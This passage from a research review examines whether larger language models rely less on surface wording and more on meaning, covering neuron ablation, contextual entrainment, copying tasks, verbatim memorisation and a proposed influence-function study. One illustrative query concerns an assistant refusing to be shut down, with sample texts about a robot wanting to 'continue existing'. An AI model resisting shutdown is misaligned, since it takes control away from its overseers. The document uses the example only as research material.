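| Pythia, 410 million | 0.68 | 19.5 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.78 | 8.6 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.81 | 13.6 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.72 | 7.0 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.77 | 6.8 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 0.84 | 9.9 |

$R^2$ rises with size in both families, and few other internal measurements show a steady trend in more than one family. This could mean that larger models organise tasks more systematically. But the average error doesn't fall steadily with size, and weaker models' averages are noisier because they answer fewer prompts correctly. Even without these complications, the result would show that tasks with similar representations are learned in similar ways, not that the representations depend less on wording.

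### When a function spreads over more neurons

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) studies whether models represent who did what to whom. "The dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same words but swap the agent (the one who acts) and the victim, so a model can't identify the agent from the words alone.

The researchers trained four models with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on Wikipedia text. They tested whether a linear classifier could find the answer to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in the models' activations. The F1 score measures the overlap between the words the classifier selected and the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

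With the trained networks held fixed, the score rose with size from 36.4 to 44.7. A wider model gives the classifier more numbers, which alone could raise the score, but untrained networks of the same sizes improved only from 24.2 to 26.1. This version of the test allowed the word embeddings to adapt to the task. In a stricter version that prevented nearly all of this, the trained networks did no better than untrained ones at the two smallest sizes, but beat them by 2.7 and 3.6 points at the two largest. Information about roles therefore increased with size, though all four models are far smaller than the smallest one in the 2023 study.

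Measurements on individual neurons give a very different impression. Griffiths and Musolesi identified neurons that respond selectively to agents, disabled them, and measured how the score on questions about agents changed. They repeated this on two public model families.

| Family | Parameters | Change in score on agents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Own models | 0.4 million | −2.9 |
| | 3.2 million | −1.9 |
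| | 18.9 million | +1.9 |
| | 57 million | +14.4 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −9.4 |
| | 355 million | −0.8 |
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 |
| | 160 million | −1.5 |
| | 410 million | +0.5 |

In both the researchers' own models and the two GPT-2 models, a linear classifier found more information about roles in the larger networks. The Pythia figures alone, however, might suggest that the 410-million-parameter model hardly represents agents at all.

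A likely explanation is that larger models spread the function over more neurons. Suppose 40 neurons contribute equally to identifying agents in a small model and 400 do so in a large one. Disabling 20 of these neurons would remove half of the function in the small model but only 5 per cent in the large one, even though both models identify agents equally well. The researchers selected at most 20 neurons per layer for all roles together, which is about 4 per cent of a layer in the smallest of their own models and less than 1 per cent in the largest.

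Disabling whole components gives a similar result. Griffiths and Musolesi switched off one component (an attention or multilayer perceptron layer) at a time and counted how many they needed to account for 80 per cent of the total effect on agents. The number rose from 2.3 of 4 components in their smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in the larger GPT-2 model, so any one component mattered less. They describe this as a shift from a concentrated to a distributed organisation. However, the share of components needed fell from 58 to 44 per cent, so the effect became slightly more concentrated in proportion to the size of the network.

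The evidence that the effect fades is stronger than the evidence that it reverses. The researchers interpret the positive values in the table as a sign that agent neurons begin to interfere with the task in larger models. But the rise of 14.4 points comes from a single training run that started from a score of only 9.6. The Pythia value is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The researchers also retrained their own models after removing neurons, but they didn't retrain the public models.

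Disabling the neurons for expressions of time, however, had a larger effect in the larger GPT-2 model, where it lowered the score on time questions by 3.9 points, compared with 0.5 in the smaller one. The effect of disabling a few neurons can therefore shrink or grow with model size, and neither change by itself shows how abstract a model's representations are.

### Dictionaries that miss more of a larger model

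Feature dictionaries can produce a misleading trend too. A larger model probably represents more concepts, so a dictionary with a fixed number of features will cover a smaller share of them. How this affects the measured sharing of features between languages depends on which features the dictionary misses.

Suppose a paragraph and its translation each activate 200 features in a small model, 100 of them shared. The overlap is 100 shared features out of 300 distinct ones, or 0.33. In a larger model, each text activates twice as many features and the same proportion are shared, so the true overlap is also 0.33. The dictionary captures all the active features in the small model but only half of those in the larger one.

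| What the dictionary captures | Shared features | Specific features per language | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, everything | 100 | 100 | 0.33 |
| Large model, mostly shared features | 150 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Large model, mostly specific features | 50 | 150 | 0.14 |

The dictionary might learn shared features more easily because they are active in text from every language and so appear in more of its training examples. The larger model would then seem to share more features across languages than it does. But if many shared features stand for rare, abstract ideas, the dictionary would miss them more often, and the measurement would hide a real increase in sharing.

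Lindsey and colleagues add error terms to their analysis of individual prompts for whatever the features fail to capture. These terms measure how much is missing, but nobody can interpret them, so we can't tell whether what is missing is shared or language-specific. The greater overlap in Haiku is therefore evidence of more conceptual representations only if the dictionaries captured shared and language-specific features about equally well in both models.

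## Does behaviour depend less on surface wording in larger models?

If larger models generalise more conceptually, shared words should affect their answers less and meaning should affect them more. Researchers can test this without influence scores or feature dictionaries by changing the wording of a text and checking whether the answer changes. Bandel and colleagues found earlier that larger models were less likely to judge two texts related just because they shared words. But in tests from 2025 and 2026, larger models resisted some kinds of misleading wording better and others worse, and they reproduced more of their training text word for word.

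### Distracting words in the prompt

Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to favour a word just because it appeared earlier in the prompt. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured it in six Pythia models and seven models from another open family, Cerebras-GPT, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They put a short context before factual prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Each context contained a distractor, a word that would be a wrong answer.

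To measure the pull of a distractor $d$, they compared its logit, or raw score, with and without the context:

$$\Delta_d = \text{logit}(d \mid \text{context}) - \text{logit}(d \mid \text{no context}).$$

A positive value means the context made the model favour the distractor. The table gives the average pull in the smallest and largest Pythia models, from about a million prompts of each type.

| Context | Example | Distractor | Pythia 410 million | Pythia 12 billion |
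|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Irrelevant | Dolphins are mammals. | mammals | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Random | Telescope. | Telescope | 1.68 | 2.78 |

The pull falls with model size in related and counterfactual contexts but rises in irrelevant and random ones. Cerebras-GPT shows the same pattern. The curves Kukreja and colleagues fitted to the Pythia results imply that a false statement pulls about 45 per cent less on a model with ten times as many parameters, while a random word pulls about 43 per cent more.

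This is evidence against a single trend from wording to meaning. The effect of a random word rose with model size, but it should have fallen the most if larger models simply depended less on wording, because only the word's presence in the prompt connects it with the answer. At 410 million parameters, a false statement raised its distractor almost three times as much as a random word did, but at 12 billion, the random word had the larger effect. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so the amount of text can't explain the change.

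Kukreja and colleagues suggest that two mechanisms, pattern matching and semantic filtering, grow stronger with model size. Pattern matching makes any word that has appeared in the prompt more likely, whatever it means. Semantic filtering suppresses words that conflict with the model's learned knowledge. In related and counterfactual contexts, filtering outweighs pattern matching. In irrelevant and random contexts, they argue, only pattern matching operates.

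They did not look inside the models for either mechanism. Their account also doesn't clearly explain why filtering would not apply to "telescope", which conflicts with what a model knows about German cities at least as clearly as "Munich" does. Larger models may instead have learned better that words tend to recur within a text. In that case, a random word would influence them more as a side effect of better prediction.

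Despite the stronger pull, the larger model still gives the correct answer better odds than the smaller one does. In the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, the average logits imply that the correct answer is about 530 times as likely as the random word without the context and about 250 times as likely with it. In the largest, the ratio falls from about 33,500 to about 3,800. After a false statement, the smallest model favours the false answer by about 250 to 1, while the largest favours the correct one by nearly 3 to 1.

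Part of the improvement on false statements arises because larger models give the counterfactual distractor a higher logit even without any context. This average logit rises from 3.65 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 6.19 in the largest, which accounts for about a third of the fall in how much the false statement raises it. Larger models may already associate Munich with Germany, so the false statement adds less.

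These experiments concern words in the prompt, not in the training data. A model could therefore become more likely to repeat a random word while also learning more from thematically related training texts.

### Copying an example or applying a rule

A prompt can also contain examples of a task, and a model can answer by copying the nearest example or by working out the rule behind them. Ordinary tests often can't distinguish these strategies because both give the same answer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the two strategies give different answers.

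Each prompt defines endings for invented words. For example, "big" adds "-or", "small" adds "-il", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The prompt then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to give the form for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

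The researchers compared the probability of the copied form with that of the correct form. They also measured how often the correct form ranked first among all four combinations of endings, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance. They tested each of 17 models on 320 prompts.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Copied form's share of the two probabilities (%) | Correct form ranked first (%) |
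|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 91, 75, 73, 83, 80 | 3, 5, 12, 3, 7 |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 | 58, 21, 16 | 11, 69, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 86, 49, 10, 2 | 1, 17, 83, 95 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 | 50, 9, 1, 0 | 34, 86, 99, 100 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 9 | 84 |

Copying falls steadily with size in OLMo 2 and both Qwen families, but not in Pythia, where the 12-billion-parameter model copies more than the 1.4-billion one. Differences between families are larger than most differences within them. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters ranks the correct form first more often than OLMo 2 with 13 billion (86 against 79 per cent). That gap is only about 22 prompts, but the smaller model also gives less probability to the copied form and writes the correct form more often when it has no options to choose from (43 against 33 per cent). Something other than parameter count must explain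 why a model less than a seventh the size does at least as well.

Yang and colleagues deleted the closest example to confirm that it caused the copying. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the copied form was about 8 times as likely as the correct one before the deletion, and the correct form was about 3 times as likely afterwards. Deleting unrelated lines of the same length had almost no effect.

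The deletion also shows how dependence on the example changes with model size. It raised the log ratio of the correct form to the copied form by 3.52 in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 1.51 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and lowered it slightly in the 8-billion-parameter model. In Pythia, the rise was about the same at 1.4 billion parameters (3.20) as at 2.8 billion (3.30).

Pythia's short training may explain much of its failure. Yang and colleagues followed OLMo 2 7B through its training, blocking its attention to one part of the prompt at a time to see which part controlled the answer. The ending in the closest example had more effect than the requested word ("many" in the example above) until between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens. The model's accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. Pythia's training stopped at 300 billion tokens, before the point where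 the requested word began to have more effect in OLMo 2. But long training isn't always enough, since OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, still preferred the copied form after 5 trillion tokens.

The content of the training text can matter more than model size or training time. The researchers continued training SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on text in which 3 per cent of the sequences defined invented endings and then used them. After 50 million tokens of this text, the copied form's share had fallen from 82 per cent to nearly zero. No increase in size within the Pythia family had a comparable effect.

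Similar documents also raised five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to nearly perfect scores on the task, but didn't improve their results on two other tests of combining rules. A model can therefore learn to pass this test without getting better at applying rules in general, so passing it is weak evidence of broad conceptual generalisation, even in the families where copying falls with size.

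### Verbatim memorisation

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reported that larger models reproduce training text word for word, the most literal kind of dependence on wording, more than smaller models do. If larger models stored meaning instead of wording, they should do this less. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) confirms the finding on a small scale, as its 1-billion-parameter Llama model memorised less than a 3-billion-parameter one trained in the same conditions. *ParaPO* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that memorisation is stronger on factual tasks than on reasoning tasks, which fits the view that the effect of size depends on the task.

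The best-controlled comparison comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same English text, using either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into this text, choosing at random how many copies of each to include, from none to 256, which let them distinguish memorised passages from ones that were merely easy to predict. On every task, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more from the same number of copies and needed fewer copies before memorisation became measurable. Training on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion weakened memorisation, because the inserted texts made up a smaller share of the training data.

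Larger models seem to need far fewer repetitions to memorise a text. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model needed about 64 exposures to a text before it could recall much of it exactly, and extrapolates that a 70-billion one might need only two or three. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that after six passes over the same documents, models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1 per cent of them, while two 70-billion-parameter Llama models had memorised 47 and 67 per cent. A 405-billion-parameter model memorised more slowly than a 70-billion one. The researchers think this is because they used the same training settings for every size.

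Other exceptions show that the training method matters too. In *Shared Path* (2025), memorisation grew with size in GPT-type models, but in the mT5 family, which has a different architecture and learns by filling in masked text, the largest model memorised less than a smaller one. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters whose developers left some tokens out of the training loss, so that the models never learned long passages without gaps. Neither model reproduced test passages it had seen up to 128 times. Larger models therefore memorise more under ordinary training, but developers can prevent this.

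A larger model might also remember a passage's meaning but vary its wording, and tests that require an exact match would miss this. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested for small variations. They gave each model 50 tokens of a text and estimated the probability that it would continue with the next 50, with up to five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. They counted a sequence as extractable if this probability was at least 1 in 1,000.

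The number of sequences from *The Great Gatsby* that could be extracted from Llama 2 rose from 240 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 535 at 13 billion and 4,324 at 70 billion, about 39 per cent of the sequences in the book. Of these, the number that could be extracted only when the test allowed small changes rose from 76 to 1,606.

The researchers also calculated how much of each sequence's extraction probability came from the exact wording. For Llama 2 and *The Great Gatsby*, this share fell substantially with size. For OLMo 2 and Wikipedia, it was very low at every size but rose slightly, and for Pythia and emails from the company Enron, it rose sharply. So recall doesn't become looser with size in every model family or kind of text. Even in the Llama results, the variations were mostly in spelling, punctuation and minor syntax. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the models may have trained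 on several editions of the book, so the variations are poor evidence that the larger model had stored the meaning instead of the words.

### How memorisation and abstraction can grow together

Memorising more text doesn't prevent a model from generalising better. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing a trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If the trained model gives a text $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and the reference model gives it $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, the number of bits memorised is

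$$\log_2 \frac{\max\{p(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-70}$. The trained model has memorised 30 bits about that passage. If the reference model predicts the passage just as well, the trained model has memorised nothing specific to it. For example, a model that can add may not need to memorise a correct sum, because it would produce the sum anyway.

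Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn, and estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, their models memorised individual passages until they reached this capacity. With more text, they memorised less and learned more patterns that many passages share. Larger models memorised more of the same training text.

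If the estimate holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Such a model can't store most of its training text, so it has to learn general patterns, but it can still store some passages, especially those it sees repeatedly. A larger model has room for more passages and more patterns. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* likewise attributes better generalisation and greater memorisation to the same increase in capacity.

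Better general prediction also makes exact recall easier. A 50-token continuation counts as extractable if the model gives it a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. Raising the average from 0.85 to 0.88 raises the probability of the whole continuation from about 0.0003 to about 0.0017, which is above the threshold. A model that is slightly better at predicting grammar and common phrases therefore needs to store less about a passage to reproduce it.

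Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 models on Wikipedia text written after their training data was collected, and models of every size reproduced almost none of it. General prediction alone therefore cannot explain the larger models' recall of other passages. They must have stored something specific about the passages they could recall.

Growing memorisation is therefore compatible with the 2023 finding that larger models draw on more thematically related texts for role-play and reasoning queries, because the same model can use a novel's theme for one query and its exact sentences for another. Growing memorisation does contradict the stronger claim that larger models depend less on wording in everything they do.

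### Questions worded differently from the training text

The most direct behavioural test of conceptual generalisation is to teach models of several sizes the same facts in one wording and then ask about them in another. The *Hubble* models come closest to this. Wei and colleagues trained additional 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models on text containing many paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies. These models could answer queries that were not in their training text, so they had learned more than fixed strings.

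The researchers also gave the 8-billion-parameter models only a person's name and asked for a detail such as the university the person attended. When each biography had appeared many times in training, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. Both models were the same size, so the result shows that varied wording helps a model learn a fact more flexibly, but leaves open whether a larger model learns more flexibly from the same text. The queries also put the name before the answer, so they don't test the reversed word order that removed almost all influence in the 2023 experiments.

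The same approach failed for exam questions. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but the models could not answer the original questions. They also added questions from WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to, to the training text, either as completed sentences or as multiple-choice questions. Models tested in the format not used for training did worse on these questions than on ones they had never seen. Whether a model can use what it has learned in a new form seems to depend heavily on the task, even when the model and most of its training text stay the same.

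Other studies reword the question without controlling what the model learned. *RoParQ* (2025) measures how consistently models answer paraphrased versions of a question. In the Llama 3.1 family, both consistency and accuracy rose from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters and again at 405 billion. But a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters had the second-highest accuracy of all models tested and was also highly consistent. *RoParQ* suggests this may be due to distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's outputs. Distillation could also partly explain Qwen3's strong results on the copying task.

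Consistency across different wordings is hard to compare between models that differ in accuracy. Suppose that two models' chances of answering correctly don't depend on wording. If one model is 60 per cent accurate, it would get two independently answered versions of a question both right 36 per cent of the time. If the other is 90 per cent accurate, it would do so 81 per cent of the time. The more accurate model would look more consistent, although neither is sensitive to wording. To show that larger models are less sensitive, researchers would have to compare models on questions that they answer equally well.

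Large models are still sensitive to some changes in wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open models with 70 billion to 120 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish. The usual method scores each answer option by the probability of its exact wording. When the researchers instead used the most probable paraphrase of each option, the gap between English and Spanish scores narrowed, so part of the gap was due to phrasing. Paraphrasing only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points, but this exaggerates the effect because the correct answer gets several chances and each wrong answer gets only one.

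## What evidence would establish a general scaling pattern

Lists of the most influential passages can't settle these disputes, because a thematic passage can rank high if theme becomes more influential or if wording becomes less influential. To tell which happened, researchers would have to score the same texts on models of many sizes, varying the texts' wording and theme separately.

### Separate effects for wording and theme

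Each query needs four groups of texts. For the assistant's refusal to be shut down, they could contain texts like these:

| | On the query's theme | On another theme |
|---|---|---|
| Shares its wording | A robot begs its owner to let it "continue existing" | A news report says a coalition has no right to "continue existing" |
| Different wording | A man dying of thirst struggles to stay alive | A recipe for soup |

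Let $I_{11}$ be the average influence of texts that share both wording and theme, $I_{10}$ of those that share only wording, $I_{01}$ of those that share only theme, and $I_{00}$ of those that share neither. The wording effect $w$ and the theme effect $t$ are

$$w=\frac{(I_{10}-I_{00})+(I_{11}-I_{01})}{2},\qquad t=\frac{(I_{01}-I_{00})+(I_{11}-I_{10})}{2}.$$

The theme share is the theme effect divided by the sum of both, $t/(w+t)$. Here is an example with invented scores:

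| Model | Neither | Wording only | Theme only | Both | $w$ | $t$ | Theme share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 810 million | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 52 billion | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Because the theme share is a ratio, it doesn't matter that one model's scores are all lower than another's, as in the 2023 results. But damping still affects the share, as does scaling gradients to equal length.

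In this example, the wording effect falls to an eighth of its original size while the theme effect triples. The theme effect's share would have risen to 0.5 even if the effect had stayed at 0.1, so researchers should publish both effects as well as the share. The results would show that larger models learn more from thematically related texts only if the theme effect grew after adjusting for the probability each model assigns to the completion.

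The share is unreliable when an effect is negative. If the wording effect is −0.1 and the theme effect is 0.2, the share is 2, which is meaningless. If the effects are −0.1 and −0.3, the share is 0.75, the same as for the large model above, even though shared wording and shared theme now both make the completion less likely. When both effects are close to zero, a small error in either can change the share to almost any value.

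The share can also mislead when theme matters mainly in combination with wording. Suppose texts sharing neither theme nor wording score 0, those sharing only one score 0.1, and those sharing both score 1. The theme share is then 0.5, even though a text with the same theme in different words has hardly any influence. The difference $I_{01}-I_{00}$, here 0.1, measures that influence directly and is the closest of these measures to conceptual generalisation.

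### Why two sizes aren't enough

Model sizes differ by large factors, so it makes sense to measure the change per tenfold increase in parameters. An increase from 810 million to 52 billion parameters is a factor of 64, or 1.81 tenfold steps. The invented share rises by 0.64 over that range, a slope of 0.35 per tenfold increase.

A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so results from two model sizes can't test whether the relationship is linear. This line also can't be right far outside the range of those sizes, because the share would exceed 1 above about 265 billion parameters and be negative below about 390 million.

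A bounded curve avoids this. If $s$ is the theme share and both effects are positive, then

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=\ln\frac{t}{w}.$$

This quantity, the log-odds, can take any value, so it can rise in a straight line while the share stays between 0 and 1. In the example it rises from −2.08 to 1.10, or 1.76 per tenfold increase. About two thirds of that rise comes from the wording effect weakening, and one third from the theme effect strengthening.

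A straight line can always be drawn through two points, so testing five model sizes would leave three points to check the line. Five sizes could also reveal a sudden jump or a levelling off. However, adding sizes does little to reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs. If these differences change a model's average share by about 0.05, the standard error of the slope is 0.039 with only the smallest and largest models, and 0.035 with five evenly spaced sizes over the same range. Using more queries would not reduce either figure. Training three models at each of the five sizes, with different random seeds, would reduce the standard error to 0.020.

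### Writing the texts

Researchers don't have to find all four groups of texts in the training data, because influence functions can also score texts the model wasn't trained on, as Grosse and colleagues did with their sentences about Astrobia. A language model could write most of the texts, and people could check them.

Rewriting a text to remove shared words can change other things about it. *FormBench* (2026), a test of searching patents for formulations, used a language model to rewrite 1,500 search queries until their word overlap with the target passage, weighted towards rare words, had at least halved. The score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by 77 per cent, but the scores of six neural search models also fell, by 43 to 52 per cent. *FormBench* attributes the neural models' drop to an effect of the rewritten queries that lowers every method's score. In an influence study, researchers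 could also rewrite the texts that keep the query's wording, so that rewriting affects all four groups equally.

The rewritten queries also kept some word overlap, since their BM25 score was still almost a quarter of the original. Researchers should therefore also calculate the theme share using BM25 scores in place of influence scores. BM25 measures only word overlap, so this share should be close to zero. If it is 0.2, the supposedly thematic texts still share words with the query, and a model's share of 0.2 would be no evidence of conceptual generalisation.

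Idioms naturally separate wording from meaning. *IdioLink* (2026) tests whether search methods can match an expression used idiomatically with texts that have the same meaning but don't contain the expression. For "kick the bucket", some texts could describe someone kicking a real bucket and others a death. BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query, did fairly well on the first ten results, with a score of 59 out of 100, but it scored only 36 on a measure that covers all the relevant texts. Studies that examine only the ten most influential passages could likewise overestimate how much wording matters.

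For factual queries, the training passages in all four groups should also contain the answer in the same position, because in the 2023 study a passage's influence almost disappeared when the answer was missing or came before the description. For grammatical queries, shared structure should replace shared theme as the criterion, and the structural conditions that Dai and colleagues used could define the groups.

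### Sampling tasks and rating passages

The claim is about language models in general, so researchers should draw tasks at random from a published list, then draw queries at random within each task. The list should include role-play, satire, maths, code, facts and translation, as well as famous quotations as a check on the method, because all three views predict little change for them. Researchers should fix the sample before calculating any scores so that they can't favour queries that show the expected shift.

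Researchers should also choose the attribution methods in advance. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim, and that a single kind of method can give an incomplete view. Using both EK-FAC and a method that treats curvature differently would show whether the slope depends on the method.

The four groups of texts can show what a model could learn from, but not which real passages influenced it most. Finding those passages requires searching the training data, and people must then judge the results. Raters should see the passages found for all model sizes in random order, without knowing which size each was found for, and judge only whether each passage shares the query's theme. BM25 can measure the shared wording.

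Some of the passages should be chosen at random, to show how often raters find a shared theme by chance. If they find one in 20 per cent of random passages and 60 per cent of influential ones, only the 40-point difference counts as evidence.

### An average slope or a slope in every group

Because any peculiarity of a model affects all its queries, researchers need a mixed-effects model, a regression in which the height and slope of the line can vary between groups. If $y$ is the log-odds of the theme share and $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the number of parameters, a suitable version is

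$$y = \alpha + (\beta + b_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{family}})\,x + g_{\text{task}} + h_{\text{family}} + q_{\text{query}} + m_{\text{run}} + e.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the overall height of the line and $\beta$ is the average slope. The terms $b$ and $c$ describe how the slope differs between tasks and between model families. The terms $g$, $h$, $q$ and $m$ let some tasks, families, queries and training runs have higher shares at every model size, and $e$ is the remaining error. The regression should also include training tokens, loss and other variables that change with model size.

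Log-odds are undefined for queries with a negative effect, and leaving those queries out would bias the result. Researchers could instead fit the same regression separately to the wording effect and the theme effect, after dividing each by the spread of that query's scores on that model.

To establish a general pattern, the slopes have to be positive on nearly all tasks, not just on average. Suppose that for each tenfold increase in model size, the theme share rises by 0.60 on role-play, 0.50 on satire, 0.30 on maths and not at all on facts. The average slope is 0.35, as in the earlier example, but these results support the task-dependent view.

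The spread of slopes allows a prediction about untested tasks. If slopes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.2, about 4 per cent of tasks will have a negative slope. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about 24 per cent will.

The number of families limits how strong the evidence can be. If size had no effect and each family's slope were equally likely to be positive or negative, three families would all have positive slopes one time in eight, and five families one time in 32. Dai and colleagues faced the same limit when they used five models to test the effect of removing sentences. The results agreed across all five models, which was the strongest possible outcome, but this would still happen one time in 32 under the null hypothesis.

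### What each result would mean

| Result | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| The theme effect and theme share rise in almost every task and family | A general trend |
| The theme share rises everywhere, but only because the wording effect falls | A general trend in which texts rank highest, but not in how far models generalise |
| The share rises on reasoning and role-play but stays flat on facts, in most families | A task-dependent effect |
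| The share rises in some families and falls in others | No general trend |
| The share rises with size but not among models with equal loss | A trend with prediction quality, which larger models usually improve |
| Slopes are close to zero, with narrow margins of error | No general trend, with evidence against one |
| Margins of error are wide, or attribution methods disagree about the direction | A trend not yet shown |

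The last two rows are easy to confuse. A study with three small models could find no significant slope because it was unable to detect one. Before starting, researchers should state the smallest slope they would consider important, perhaps 0.1 per tenfold increase, and check that the design could detect a slope of that size.

### Checking the scores by retraining

Even a consistent slope could come from errors in the influence scores, so researchers should retrain at least the small models. They could do this efficiently by choosing at random, for each query, which of its four groups of texts to add to the training data. Every run would then test all the queries at once, and a set of runs with different random choices would give the true wording and theme effects to compare with the estimates.

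Dai and colleagues trained 270 models of 67 million parameters to check the effect of removing sentences. The whole validation took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or 21 per model, so twenty runs of the proposed design with models of that size would take about 420 GPU-hours. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, and twenty runs with a model ten times as large would take roughly 42,000 GPU-hours.

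Retraining effects also depend on how well a model has learned the task. In the same study, when the researchers removed influential sentences, the models lost the most accuracy on the grammatical patterns they knew least well (rank correlation −0.78). A small model could therefore seem more sensitive to its training data just because it is less competent, so researchers should compare effects at similar levels of accuracy.

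Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Dai and colleagues cite *Small-to-Large Generalization* as a reason to think their method may still work at larger scale, and the 2023 study as a reason to expect that the influential sentences would change.

Short additional training can extend the check to larger models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, trained models with 124 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on 512 more sequences. They repeated the training 50 times for each model, leaving out a different sequence each time, and compared the changes in loss with the attribution scores. The same procedure on several sizes of one model family would show whether the scores' accuracy changes with size, but only for text used at the end of training.

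The method matters a great deal in such tests. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and retrained it 400 times on different subsets of the data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.98 for MAGIC, which calculates derivatives through the whole training run, but only 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. MAGIC needs access to the training process, so it can't trace the pretraining of a model whose developers released only the final version. Researchers could still use it on small models to test whether EK-FAC systematically favours shared wording.

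### Available models

No open model family meets every requirement.

| Family | Sizes | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight from 70 million to 12 billion | Public training text and 154 checkpoints per model | Nothing near 52 billion |
| Cerebras-GPT | Seven from 111 million to 13 billion | A second family with many sizes | Nothing near 52 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Public training text and checkpoints | Only four sizes, which is a weak test of a curve |
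| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | Extends beyond 52 billion | Two sizes, and a training loss that leaves out some tokens |
| Qwen2.5 | Seven from 0.5 to 72 billion | The widest range | No public training text |

Pythia is the best starting point. Nishida and colleagues have already measured a different kind of influence at six of its sizes. One run failed in their tests, and it could have distorted the slope if it had been the only model of its size. They had repeated runs only at 160 million and 410 million parameters, so researchers would have to assume that runs vary by chance about as much at 12 billion parameters as at 410 million.

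Qwen2.5 covers the range of model sizes in which the 2023 shift occurred. Researchers could score the four groups of texts on it and estimate the curvature from similar public text, but they couldn't search its training data.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to include. Quirke and colleagues report that neither their own software nor Kronfluence, another attribution library, tracks the experts in recent models of this type. The experts usually contain most of the parameters, so scores that left them out would provide little evidence about the effect of size.

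### Software and computing costs

Liu and colleagues timed EK-FAC on Qwen models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs and sequences of 512 tokens. These speeds allow a rough estimate of the compute a full study would need. Suppose the study has 200 queries with 40 texts each, or 8,000 texts, and uses another 100,000 sequences to estimate the curvature. Searching the training data would mean scanning 10 million sequences, the minimum for most of the 2023 queries.

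| Parameters (billions) | Sequences per second | GPU-hours for the four groups of texts | GPU-hours to scan 10 million sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 337 | 0.4 | 33 |
| 7 | 83.9 | 1.4 | 130 |
| 14 | 38.6 | 3 | 290 |
| 32 | 16.1 | 7 | 690 |
| 72 | 7.2 | 17 | 1,540 |
| 110 | 5.6 | 21 | 1,980 |

Scoring the four groups of texts on all seven Qwen2.5 models would take about 31 GPU-hours. Scanning 10 million sequences with all eight Pythia models would take about 740 GPU-hours, if each runs about as fast as the Qwen model nearest in size. These figures are approximate because they are based on short runs with one query, or four for the two largest models. Scoring 200 queries at once would take longer.

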